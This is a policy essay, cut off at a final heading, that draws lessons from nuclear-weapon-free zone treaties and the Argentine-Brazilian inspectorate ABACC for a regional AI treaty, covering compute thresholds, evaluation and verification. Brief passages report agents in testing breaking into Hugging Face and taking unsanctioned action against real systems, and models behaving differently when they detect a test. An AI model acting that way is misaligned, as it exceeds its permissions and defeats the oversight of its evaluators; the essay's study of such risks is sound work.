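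These clauses probably won the treaties support from people who would not have cared about a ban on weapons their region didn't have. Samuel and colleagues found that Pacific officials still see the legacy of testing as a current problem that the treaty should address. An AI treaty could win similar support by covering harms such as AI-generated sexual images of children, along with the catastrophic risks that most voters have never encountered.

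None of the treaties bans nuclear reactors that power ships. This mattered little in the South Pacific until September 2021, when Australia, a party to Rarotonga, announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS partnership. The submarines will carry conventional weapons. Their reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb, but a reactor is not an explosive device.

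The three partners maintain that the plan complies with Rarotonga, and they seem to be right about the wording. Many people in the region object that it violates the spirit of the treaty. Samuel and colleagues see the dispute as more about perception and reassurance than law, and warn that a legal defence may not be enough once neighbours believe a member is ignoring the treaty's purpose.

Stricter wording on peaceful use might not have prevented the dispute, because drafters who want to exclude a neighbouring technology have to name it. Tlatelolco requires members to use nuclear material exclusively for peaceful purposes, which the NPT does not. But Argentina and Brazil declared in their 1991 agreement that nuclear propulsion, including for submarines, is a peaceful application, and Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine.

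### Banning training above a compute threshold

For AI, a limit on training compute seems closest to the nuclear definitions, because it sets a legal threshold that can be measured. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, at which developers must publish safety information and report incidents, but it does not forbid the training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. It is designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. The same thresholds would have quite different effects in a region with no frontier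 developer.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so we assume 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips deliver 4 × 10^18 operations a second and complete a run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, about 289 days. The table gives the time for other combinations.

| Chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
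|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Suppose a region has one large data centre, with 10,000 of these chips. A ban at 10^26 would apply only to a run that used the whole centre for more than nine months. An owner with other customers is unlikely to allow that, so the ban would neither burden the region nor change anything until someone built a centre several times larger. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the ban would not have covered GPT-5.

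A ban on training runs of 10^24 operations or more would cover a run that used the whole centre for three days, or a tenth of it for a month. It would cover nearly any serious attempt to train a general-purpose model from scratch. Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A government that wants a model fluent in Swahili or Quechua would want to be free to train something similar.

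MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover even smaller training runs. A university team using 100 chips would exceed it in about three days, so it would need approval first.

A regional drafter might reasonably choose a threshold between these numbers. The example centre would need 29 days to reach 10^25, the level at which European Union law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A ban at that level would allow Apertus but prohibit Mistral's latest model, which is estimated at 2 × 10^25. A compute ban at any of these levels binds the region's own universities, start-ups and government laboratories, along with foreigners who rent its chips, but it doesn't affect models that already exist elsewhere. Its main benefit is assurance that no member will become the next host of frontier training. That assurance has some value, but hosting frontier training was not really the danger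 that worried the signatories of the September Call.

A developer could also get round the threshold by renting chips outside the region, downloading a foreign model and training it further, or teaching a small model to imitate a large one trained elsewhere. Counting additional training helps with downloaded models, and MIRI's draft text sets a lower limit of 10^23 for that training.

#### Why a fixed threshold ages

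The nuclear definitions have lasted because the physics of an explosion has not changed. Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and better algorithms and data keep changing the relation between the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that these improvements cut the compute for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, and the example data centre could train it in less than four days instead of 289. A few months later, the model would fall below the threshold of MIRI's ban. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, possibly much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

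Chips also get cheaper, so more ordinary users reach the threshold every year. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less effective against dangerous models while inconveniencing more people who aren't building them.

Drafters could put the number in an annex and let a technical body change it. Pelindaba's ordinary amendment procedure would be far too slow, because it requires a two-thirds vote and then ratification by a majority of the members. But governments would have to trust the technical body a good deal, since it could make a national project illegal halfway through by lowering the number. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. Pelindaba's research ban is only a loose precedent for this, because few African scientists were working on bombs in 1996, while people study machine learning at almost every university.

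### Banning the data centres

A ban on hosting large training runs would correspond to the ban on stationing foreign nuclear weapons. It would mainly bind the companies that build data centres and the foreign developers that rent them.

A hosting ban would be a substantial sacrifice for some of the states that might sign. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway, which they planned to fill with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. On the assumptions above, a centre of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. Norway, which helped launch the Call, would have to turn away a real investor, whereas Kenya would give up much less.

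A ban on AI training in Norway would probably reduce risk only a little, because developers would train in Texas instead. It could slow them down if power and suitable sites were scarce everywhere else, or if many of the most attractive hosts joined the ban.

Evasion would be fairly easy without inspectors on site. In much of today's training, a model produces answers that a program scores, and from outside the building this looks a lot like serving customers. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access at first and ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit would be hard to evade. The limit would also put most university clusters under supervision. Drafters should work out how such inspections would operate before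 adopting a hosting ban.

### Banning models that nobody has evaluated

The most useful ban for states that import their AI may be on deployment. A member state would forbid companies to offer a frontier model in its territory, or forbid public bodies to use one, until independent experts had tested it. This would reach foreign developers through their sales, which a limit on training would not. It would also be new almost everywhere. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the European Union imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers, and that almost no evaluation body has the power to act on what it finds.

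A treaty requiring that models be "evaluated" would need to specify who does the testing, how much access they get and what result is good enough. Otherwise, a developer could comply by paying a friendly firm for a short report. The treaty would also need to define how large a change makes a new model, because developers update their models frequently.

Such a rule could protect hospitals, schools and power companies from products with known faults and give developers another reason to test before they sell. People could still evade it by using a foreign service through a private network or by downloading a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A local company might also buy software without knowing which model runs inside it.

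The more serious limit is that a deployment ban doesn't cover the testing that comes before deployment, when a model can already do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, not in a product on sale. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A country could refuse every untested model and still be harmed by one that a foreign company was testing.

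### Banning capabilities

A ban could instead specify capabilities that no model may have. This is partly the idea behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed it. They asked governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026, but governments have not done so with less than a month left.

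The campaign endorses no particular red line but gives examples, which it divides into behaviours of AI systems and uses of them. The behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, self-copying or significant self-improvement without human authorisation, and operating in a way that prevents people from shutting the system down immediately after losing control of it. In the campaign's first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. The same six areas came up each time, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and children's safety. This suggests that participants agree on which subjects matter, though agreeing on a definition is much harder.

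A ban on dangerous AI capabilities would raise the same dispute as peaceful nuclear explosions, because the same capability can help or harm. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or a criminal exploit it. One of the campaign's examples sets the limit at models that find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. But whether a model exceeds that limit depends partly on the defenders, and a regulator might find out only after an attack. The Latin American drafters could offer Brazil the benefits of a nuclear explosion without possession of the device, because a nuclear power could carry out the explosion. A similar compromise might let approved security teams, but not the general public, use a restricted model.

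A strict version of the ban on models that nobody can shut down would also rule out open release of any model capable enough for loss of control to be a concern, because a developer cannot recall every copy of a model once it has published the weights. Some of the ban's supporters may not intend this. Open models are the ones that states without frontier developers can most easily run and adapt.

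A capability ban would bind almost nobody in a region with no frontier developer unless members also kept prohibited models off their markets. It would address the worst risks most directly, but only if tests could reliably detect the banned capability. Testers can miss abilities that a better prompt would reveal, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A developer might also remove a capability for the official test and restore it later with a little training.

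### Banning uses

Uses of AI are much easier to legislate than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A use ban binds everyone in the territory, including the government, and police and courts already know how to enforce rules about conduct. The EU, for instance, prohibits some forms of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse for it.

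The drawback, as Schwab and colleagues point out, is that enforcement begins only after harm has occurred. Fines may deter a local company from manipulating children, but they will not deter an attacker in another country or stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. Governments are also well placed to evade a ban on their own surveillance by conducting it in secret.

Some bans on AI uses would not change how states in the region behave. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons could make the same promise without changing anything they do.

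A group that wanted to start with rules it could enforce would probably ban a few uses of AI and bar public bodies from buying untested models. Both rules apply to conduct that members already control. The group could later require reporting above a compute threshold, set fairly high at first.

### Where an AI ban would apply

An AI treaty would have to choose whether to cover a model's developer, its chips, its users or some combination of these, because they can be in three different countries, whereas a nuclear weapon is in one place at a time.

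The simplest territorial rule, covering chips on members' soil, would miss a Kenyan company that trained a model on rented machines in Virginia. The Treaty of Pelindaba, in the Centre for International Law's text, avoids a similar gap by forbidding members to develop nuclear explosives "by any means anywhere". The Bangkok Treaty's ban likewise applies to its members' own conduct inside and outside the zone. An AI treaty could work in the same way, with each member regulating its own companies wherever they rent computing power.

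A rule based on users would reach furthest. A group of states could claim authority over any model available to its residents, whoever made it and wherever it ran. Like the Bangkok treaty's coverage of exclusive economic zones, this would extend the rules into an area where powerful outsiders think they have rights. American companies and their government would probably resist it for similar reasons.

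Members could claim authority only over what their own ministries, hospitals and schools buy. That would resemble a state's control over visits to its ports, which the United States accepted when it signed Tlatelolco's protocol in 1968.

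## Checking compliance

The IAEA carries out the inspections in every nuclear-weapon-free zone. The regional bodies collect reports, hear complaints and give members a place to raise suspicions before they become disputes. A regional AI agency could do what these regional bodies do fairly easily, but it would have no equivalent of the IAEA to carry out inspections.

### Who checks what in the nuclear zones

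Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a new member has 180 days after ratifying to open talks with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement, which should normally be in force within another 18 months. IAEA inspectors then compare the member's nuclear material with its accounts. Twice a year the member also sends the IAEA and OPANAL a statement that nothing prohibited has happened on its territory.

A member that suspects a neighbour can ask OPANAL's secretary-general to request an explanation, if the agency's five-member Council agrees. The Council can also ask the IAEA for a special inspection, but the IAEA decides whether to carry one out. To keep the agency independent, the treaty bars citizens of Mexico, where OPANAL has its headquarters, from the post of secretary-general.

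The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Inspectors can also miss violations. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Having no inspectors is worse, though. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union breached it with a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it.

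The regional bodies differ a good deal in what they can do, and OPANAL is the strongest. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that Latin American and Caribbean governments often take nuclear questions to OPANAL first, and any member can raise a concern at its regular meetings.

AFCONE has a broader mandate but much less capacity. It is supposed to review peaceful nuclear activities, run a complaints procedure and promote nuclear science across Africa. Its secretariat dates only from 2015, six years after the African treaty entered into force, and several officials said systematic collection of information began in about 2022. The national contacts who report to it work in foreign ministries, regulators, science ministries and universities, so the reports vary in focus and quality, and AFCONE cannot afford to check them on the ground. Many member governments have only a vague idea of what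 it does.

Southeast Asia and the South Pacific use organisations that predate their treaties. ASEAN's foreign ministers form the commission for the Bangkok treaty, with an executive committee and a working group under them. The ministers have the authority to settle disputes, but they have many other duties, and the ASEAN chair changes every year. The Pacific Islands Forum can discuss the South Pacific treaty alongside test-site contamination and other regional concerns, but Pacific officials said the zone gets little political attention between meetings. Members are now trying to make more use of the treaty's own consultative committee.

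Central Asia has only yearly meetings, which its five governments take turns hosting, and officials described trouble even retrieving documents that the members had signed. But its treaty is the only zone treaty that requires every member to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Under this protocol, which is separate from the protocols for outside powers, a state must tell the IAEA more about its nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. The zone with the least developed institutions has some of the strictest inspection rules, which suggests that inspectors' legal rights matter more for detecting a violation than the size of the regional office.

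Samuel and colleagues, who wrote their April 2026 study for the Open Nuclear Network, conclude that any zone needs at least five things:

1. a recognisable focal point, such as an agency, an office in a regional organisation or a regular meeting with enough authority;
2. routine meetings where members review the treaty and raise concerns early;
3. a way to preserve records and continue work when staff and governments change;
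4. some capacity to deal with outside powers;
5. a link between the treaty and practical work such as safeguards and peaceful uses.

A group of states could probably meet all five for AI with a small permanent office and a yearly conference. The list doesn't include inspectors because the IAEA supplies them for the nuclear zones. Dean and colleagues recommend that zones without secretariats create them, and that zones that lack technical staff make more use of outside experts. An AI group would need such experts from the start.

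### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, two members of the Latin American zone, built their own inspectorate. In the early 1980s, both had sensitive nuclear plants that no international inspector visited. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had suggested to Brazil's vice-president in 1977 that the two countries check on each other, according to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, and the two countries' physics societies asked for mutual controls in 1983.

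Diplomatic papers in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* show how little Argentina and Brazil trusted each other at first. In May 1985, Argentina's foreign ministry drafted a proposal for mutual safeguards. That October a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route and flew twice over Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. When presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil met a month later, Brazil would agree only to a working group. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that someone had dug shafts at a remote site in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test.

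Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. That September, before Brazil announced publicly that it had also learned to enrich uranium, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian pilot plant the following April. At the time, neither government had a legal duty to show the other anything. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, sealed one of the shafts in September 1990. In November, he and Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, announced a common system of nuclear accounting with mutual inspections.

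Brazil and Argentina began inspections before the legal work was finished. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* transcribes a mid-1990s talk about the process by Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who worked on the common system and became an ABACC officer. Technical staff received their instructions in July 1990 and met five or six times that year. They assumed that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other country, and nobody had mentioned a new agency. In January 1991 the two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material and started ad hoc inspections.

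The formal agreement followed in July 1991 and created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. In December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards as well. It took effect in March 1994. Marzo thought the delay was useful because it gave ABACC time to prepare.

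#### How the inspections work

ABACC treats Argentina and Brazil symmetrically in almost every respect. Each country appoints two of the four commissioners, and in Marzo's time an Argentine and a Brazilian shared each area of the secretariat's work and took turns as its head. The inspectors are experts on loan, and ABACC sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine sites and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. They audit the operator's books, count and weigh items, take samples, and check seals and cameras. In the 1990s, ABACC tried to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who knew how to run that kind of plant. It also sent samples from each country to laboratories in the other.

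Brazil's enrichment plant was a difficult case because it stood on a naval base. From 1995, inspectors could arrive unannounced, and the operator could delay them for at most two hours. Marzo's Argentine counterpart planned these visits without telling him the date.

On another occasion an operator refused to give inspectors the information they requested. ABACC's secretariat faxed the four commissioners, and one told his foreign minister. The minister told the president, who ordered the responsible officials to cooperate. ABACC had the information within about a week. Marzo pointed out that the IAEA would have had to take the matter to its board, which might not meet for three months.

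Inspectors' access had limits. Marzo expected both countries to refuse if the IAEA asked to visit a factory that made enrichment centrifuges but never handled nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International has reported that neither country intended to accept the Additional Protocol, and argued that inspectors provide extra assurance when they have their own reasons to stop a neighbour from getting the bomb. That is plausible, but their inspections would be less reassuring to a third country that worried about both neighbours.

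ABACC's relations with the IAEA were awkward at first. The four-party agreement requires the two agencies to reach independent conclusions and avoid duplicating work, and these aims conflict. Marzo complained of five or six inspectors crowding into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. IAEA staff insisted on using their own measuring instruments, then borrowed ABACC's when those broke. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two agencies had agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment by ABACC's thirtieth year. ABACC had by then carried out more than 3,200 inspections.

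ABACC had 75 facilities under safeguards in 2025 and made 119 inspections, with 98 inspectors available. It is cheap by arms-control standards. Its yearly budget in the mid-1990s was $3.5 million, plus the inspectors' salaries, which Argentina and Brazil paid. The US Department of Energy helped with training and gave $400,000 for surveillance equipment.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has credited ABACC with helping to end a potential arms race. The order of events suggests that the presidents had mostly decided against a race before ABACC existed, and that the inspections made their decision believable. Either way, the arrangement depended on two conditions that are hard to reproduce for AI. Each country had facilities the other badly wanted to see, and every operator answered to a government that had signed the agreement.

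### What a regional AI inspector could see

How much an AI inspector needs to see depends on the ban. A ban on public bodies buying untested models is the easiest to check, and checking it needs no help from a frontier developer. The regional office would publish a list of tested models, and auditors would compare it with ministries' and hospitals' contracts. Suppliers would have to state which model their software uses. Members could also send in half-yearly declarations, as Tlatelolco's members do.

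#### Data centres and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. If an H100 chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, a centre with 10,000 of them needs 15 megawatts, and the local grid company will know about it. Sixteen chips need only 24 kilowatts, roughly what twenty American homes use, and would attract no attention in a university building. Power records could therefore help enforce a high compute threshold but not a limit as low as MIRI's.

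Electricity use also doesn't show what the chips are doing. To tell whether they are training a model or serving customers, an inspector would need the operator's records. A government can require these by law, because the operator is on its soil even if the tenant is an American company. The tenant may object that the records reveal trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of that concern.

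Inspectors could use records of chip imports to keep accounts, much as ABACC does for uranium. Suppose customs records show that 12,000 H100s entered a country. Inspectors find 10,500 in declared data centres, and owners can document the resale or scrapping of another 500, which leaves 1,000 missing. On the assumptions used earlier for training times, they could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 29 days but would need eight years to reach 10^26. The gap would be alarming under MIRI's ban but unimportant under a ban at California's threshold.

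Nuclear inspectors also judge a discrepancy by what someone could do with the missing material. They measure it in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. ABACC had 4,780 significant quantities under safeguards in 2025. AI has no agreed equivalent, and a threshold set as a number of chips would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved.

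Accurate chip accounts would need serial numbers, because customs forms alone cannot show whether the chips in a building are the ones that came through the port. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry of advanced chips with unique identifiers, followed by random audits. Belfield argues that this is more practical than it sounds, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies each, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This would be harder for a regional group because the chip companies are also outside the region.

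#### Released models and incidents

Anyone with an account can test a commercially available model. A regional office could check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, or whether an agent that books appointments leaks patients' files. With an open model, testers could download the weights, retrain the model to remove its refusals, and see what it can do without them.

Regional testers could do much less with a closed model. Its developer may have trained it to refuse questions about weapons, so a tester with an ordinary account would learn how well the refusals work but not what the model could do without them. The developer could also change the model the week after the test, or close the tester's account for breaking the terms of use. Such testing can find faults, but it can't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

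Incident reports would cover some of what tests miss. Members could require hospitals, banks and power companies to report serious failures involving AI, and a shared office could notice that the same model had failed in four countries. Few such systems exist yet. Schwab and colleagues find that states without frontier developers mostly run incident reporting through channels built for other purposes, with no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report and no duty to report near misses. Members could close both gaps fairly easily and without anyone's permission.

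### What it could not see

Inspectors in Nairobi or Oslo could not observe a training run in Texas. They would not know its size, what data went into it or whether the developer had continued despite warning signs. They could roughly estimate its compute from published details, as Epoch AI does, but only after the developer had announced the model.

They also could not see how a company uses its models internally. Developers use new models for their own research and programming before they go on sale. The public learned about July's testing incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, because the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents to state officials, but it gives a foreign regional body no right to see those reports.

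Models that a company never releases are the hardest to check, because a regional body might not know they exist. The nuclear equivalent would be an undeclared plant, but IAEA inspectors have some legal means to look for one in states that accept the Additional Protocol. A regional AI inspector would depend on leaks, whistleblowers and friendly intelligence services.

#### Research on verifying training

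Researchers are working on ways to check training runs without learning a company's secrets. Most of the proposals fall into a few groups.

In the simplest method, data-centre operators would send auditors regular, anonymised reports of how their chips were used, and inspectors would visit to confirm that the reports matched the machines. Belfield saw this as an extension of an American rule that required companies to notify the US government of large training runs. President Trump revoked the order behind that rule in January 2025.

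A second group of methods builds the check into the chips. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Other designs would have a chip report its location or keep a tamper-resistant log.

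Inspectors could also check the training itself. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during the run, and an inspector would pick one interval at random, repeat the computation and see whether it led from one saved copy to the next. If the declared runs accounted for nearly all the chips' working time, little would be left for a secret one. This resembles the accounting of nuclear material. The inspector would need a secure place to rerun part of a very expensive computation, and the developer would have to trust whoever ran it.

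Much of this work is still at the design stage. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make the approach less useful. All the methods need the cooperation of whoever controls the chips, so a group of outsiders could not apply them in another country, but it could try them at home. A large data centre such as the one planned near Narvik would be a good place to test whether usage reports and chip challenges work on a busy commercial site, and Norway could make a trial a condition of its permits.

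### The evaluation bodies that exist now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a shared inspectorate. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except the United States appear in Schwab and colleagues' sample of jurisdictions without a frontier developer. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

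The Network develops testing methods but does not inspect anyone. At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, it completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance explains how to choose a test for a given purpose, make results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance. This is useful groundwork for an AI treaty, because if Kenya is to accept a test that Singapore has run, the two need to agree on what a proper test involves.

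France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with little money first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises starting with light tests and running more thorough ones only if the light ones find something. This advice suits small countries especially well.

The Network's membership is a poor match for the group that signed September's Call. Only four of the Call's 20 countries (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore) belong to the Network in their own right, though the EU represents others. Norway is not a member, and neither is any Latin American state. In a February statement, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The Network can get technical help from the United States, the main host government, but would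 find it hard to agree on anything the United States opposed.

#### Access and legal footing

Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the best access of any public evaluator outside the United States. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tries to break their safeguards and measures how much the models help people who want to do harm. But Schwab and colleagues point out that it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. A developer that disliked its findings could stop submitting models.

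The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but Japan, Singapore and Canada have other arrangements. Japan's government requires tests and checks of the generative AI it buys, and repeats them after a major model update, so its leverage comes from being a customer. Singapore publishes detailed testing tools that companies may use voluntarily. Canada is expanding its institute and recruiting people to evaluate frontier models, but has not required developers to submit to evaluation.

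The law on AI evaluation is thin. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required companies to assess themselves, while thirty provided for assessment by an independent third party, sometimes as an alternative to self-assessment. Most named a kind of test without specifying a passing result. Only four, all from Australia and India, called for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, which is surprising given how much of the diplomacy is about loss of control.

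### Could a shared body do what ABACC does?

Some of ABACC's methods would transfer fairly easily to AI. The Nordic and Baltic states, for example, could lend evaluators to a common pool, train them together and send each country's staff to check another's data centres and purchasing records. They could begin before they had a treaty, as Argentina and Brazil did in January 1991. A pool would also give small countries access to specialists they could not hire alone.

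A regional AI body would not get the access that ABACC has. The operator who refused ABACC's inspectors gave way because a president could give him orders, and no president or prime minister in this group could order OpenAI or Anthropic to do the same. The inspectors would also have weaker motives. Argentines inspecting Brazil were protecting their own country from a neighbour's bomb, whereas a Norwegian has little to fear from a data centre in Estonia. The United States and China have the strongest reasons to inspect each other's AI developers, and they wouldn't need a regional body to do it.

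A shared evaluation body would therefore be more like OPANAL with a laboratory attached. It could test models on sale, keep the list of approved ones, collect declarations and incident reports, and warn members when something looked wrong. The body would help governments that now rely mostly on what developers say about their own products, but it would not tell them whether a developer abroad was training something dangerous.

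France and Canada could try something closer to ABACC. Each has legal authority over its own developer and runs a public institute that belongs to the Network. French evaluators could examine Cohere's unreleased models and training records while Canadians examined Mistral's. Neither company is at the frontier, but this need not matter for a first attempt, since Marzo described most of the sites ABACC inspected in its early years as small and experimental. Both companies would worry about showing their methods to a competitor's government. Argentina and Brazil had the same worry about their enrichment plants, so they gave inspectors only the information needed for safeguards.

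Britain would be the most valuable third member, because its law applies to Google DeepMind's offices in London. It is also the candidate Washington would be most likely to resist. The British government could better answer that resistance if France and Canada had already shown that foreign evaluators could examine unreleased models without leaking anything.

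## What the nuclear powers signed, and on what conditions

A zone treaty binds only its own members. A nuclear power's legal obligations to a zone come mainly from the protocols it has ratified. If all five powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against the members of all five zones, there would be 25 promises. The powers have ratified 17. The United States has signed three more without ratifying them, and the remaining five are for Southeast Asia, whose protocol no power has signed.

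A group of states without frontier AI developers would need signatures from outside states more than the nuclear-weapon-free zones did, because most of the activity it worried about would take place abroad. The best available evidence of what such a group could expect is how the zones' members got the nuclear powers to sign and what they conceded in return.

### Two kinds of protocol

Territorial protocols are for outside states that control land inside a zone. Under Protocol I to Tlatelolco, such a state applies the treaty's ban in territories for which it is responsible "de jure or de facto", meaning in law or only in practice. This wording allowed Britain to sign for the Falkland Islands without Argentina conceding that the islands were British.

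Assurance protocols are for the nuclear powers and contain the negative security assurance, which in Tlatelolco's Protocol II is a promise not to "use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against members. Protocol II also requires them to respect the zone and not to "contribute in any way" to a violation. The South Pacific and African treaties also have a short protocol that bans nuclear testing in the zone.

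No inspector checks whether the powers keep these promises, and a power can withdraw. To leave one of the three most recent treaties, it must give 12 months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The two oldest require only three months' notice. Under the four later treaties, a power can also decline any new duty created when members amend their treaty.

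India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but have made no such promises. Mendenhall points out that nobody has invited them to take part in the zones.

### The record

In the table, the first year in each cell is the year of signature and the second is the year of ratification. Most dates come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026), which gives the treaties' status as of 12 March 2026. Russia's early dates are those of the Soviet Union.

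| Protocol | Main promise | China | France | Russia | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco I | Apply the ban in own territories | Not asked | 1979, 1992 | Not asked | 1967, 1969 | 1977, 1981 |
| Tlatelolco II | No nuclear use against members | 1973, 1974 | 1973, 1974 | 1978, 1979 | 1967, 1969 | 1968, 1971 |
| Rarotonga 1 | Apply the ban in own territories | Not asked | 1996, 1996 | Not asked | 1996, 1997 | 1996, not ratified |
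| Rarotonga 2 and 3 | No nuclear use against members; no tests | 1987, 1988 | 1996, 1996 | 1986, 1988 | 1996, 1997 | 1996, not ratified |
| Bangkok | No nuclear use against members or within the zone | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Pelindaba I and II | No nuclear use against members; no tests | 1996, 1997 | 1996, 1996 | 1996, 2011 | 1996, 2001 | 1996, not ratified |
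| Pelindaba III | Apply the ban in own territories | Not asked | 1996, 1996 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Central Asia | No nuclear use against members | 2014, 2015 | 2014, 2014 | 2014, 2015 | 2014, 2015 | 2014, not ratified |

Two other states have territory in a zone. The Netherlands ratified Tlatelolco's Protocol I in 1971. Spain has not signed Pelindaba's Protocol III, which would cover the Canary Islands.

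Sources differ on whether France signed Protocol III to the African treaty. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* lists France as not having signed it, while the James Martin Center and Samuel and colleagues record that France signed and ratified it. The James Martin Center also gives two different years for the French ratifications, so the table uses the United Nations' date for Protocol I.

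### Twenty-five years of persuasion in Latin America

Britain signed both Latin American protocols in December 1967, ten months after the treaty opened for signature. The United States signed the assurance protocol in April 1968 and ratified it in 1971. By the time it signed, the drafters had given it much of what it wanted on ship visits and peaceful nuclear explosions.

The other three powers took longer, and Mexico did much of the persuading. Year after year, the UN General Assembly passed resolutions urging the remaining powers to sign, and Mexican presidents raised the matter in person. Luis Echeverría visited Beijing in April 1973, and China signed that August, a month after France. The Soviet Union objected that the treaty allowed peaceful explosions and did not stop foreign ships from carrying nuclear weapons through the region. It signed in May 1978, while Echeverría's successor,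 José López Portillo, was visiting Moscow. The text had not changed on either point, but the Soviet Union had become the only nuclear power outside the protocol, an awkward position for a government that regularly called for disarmament.

The territorial protocol was not fully ratified until 1992. The United States at first refused to include Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. President Carter signed the protocol in 1977, and the United States ratified it in 1981. According to Mendenhall, this committed the country to keep nuclear weapons out of both territories and Guantánamo. France signed in 1979 for its Caribbean islands and French Guiana but did not ratify until August 1992.

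### The signatures of 1996

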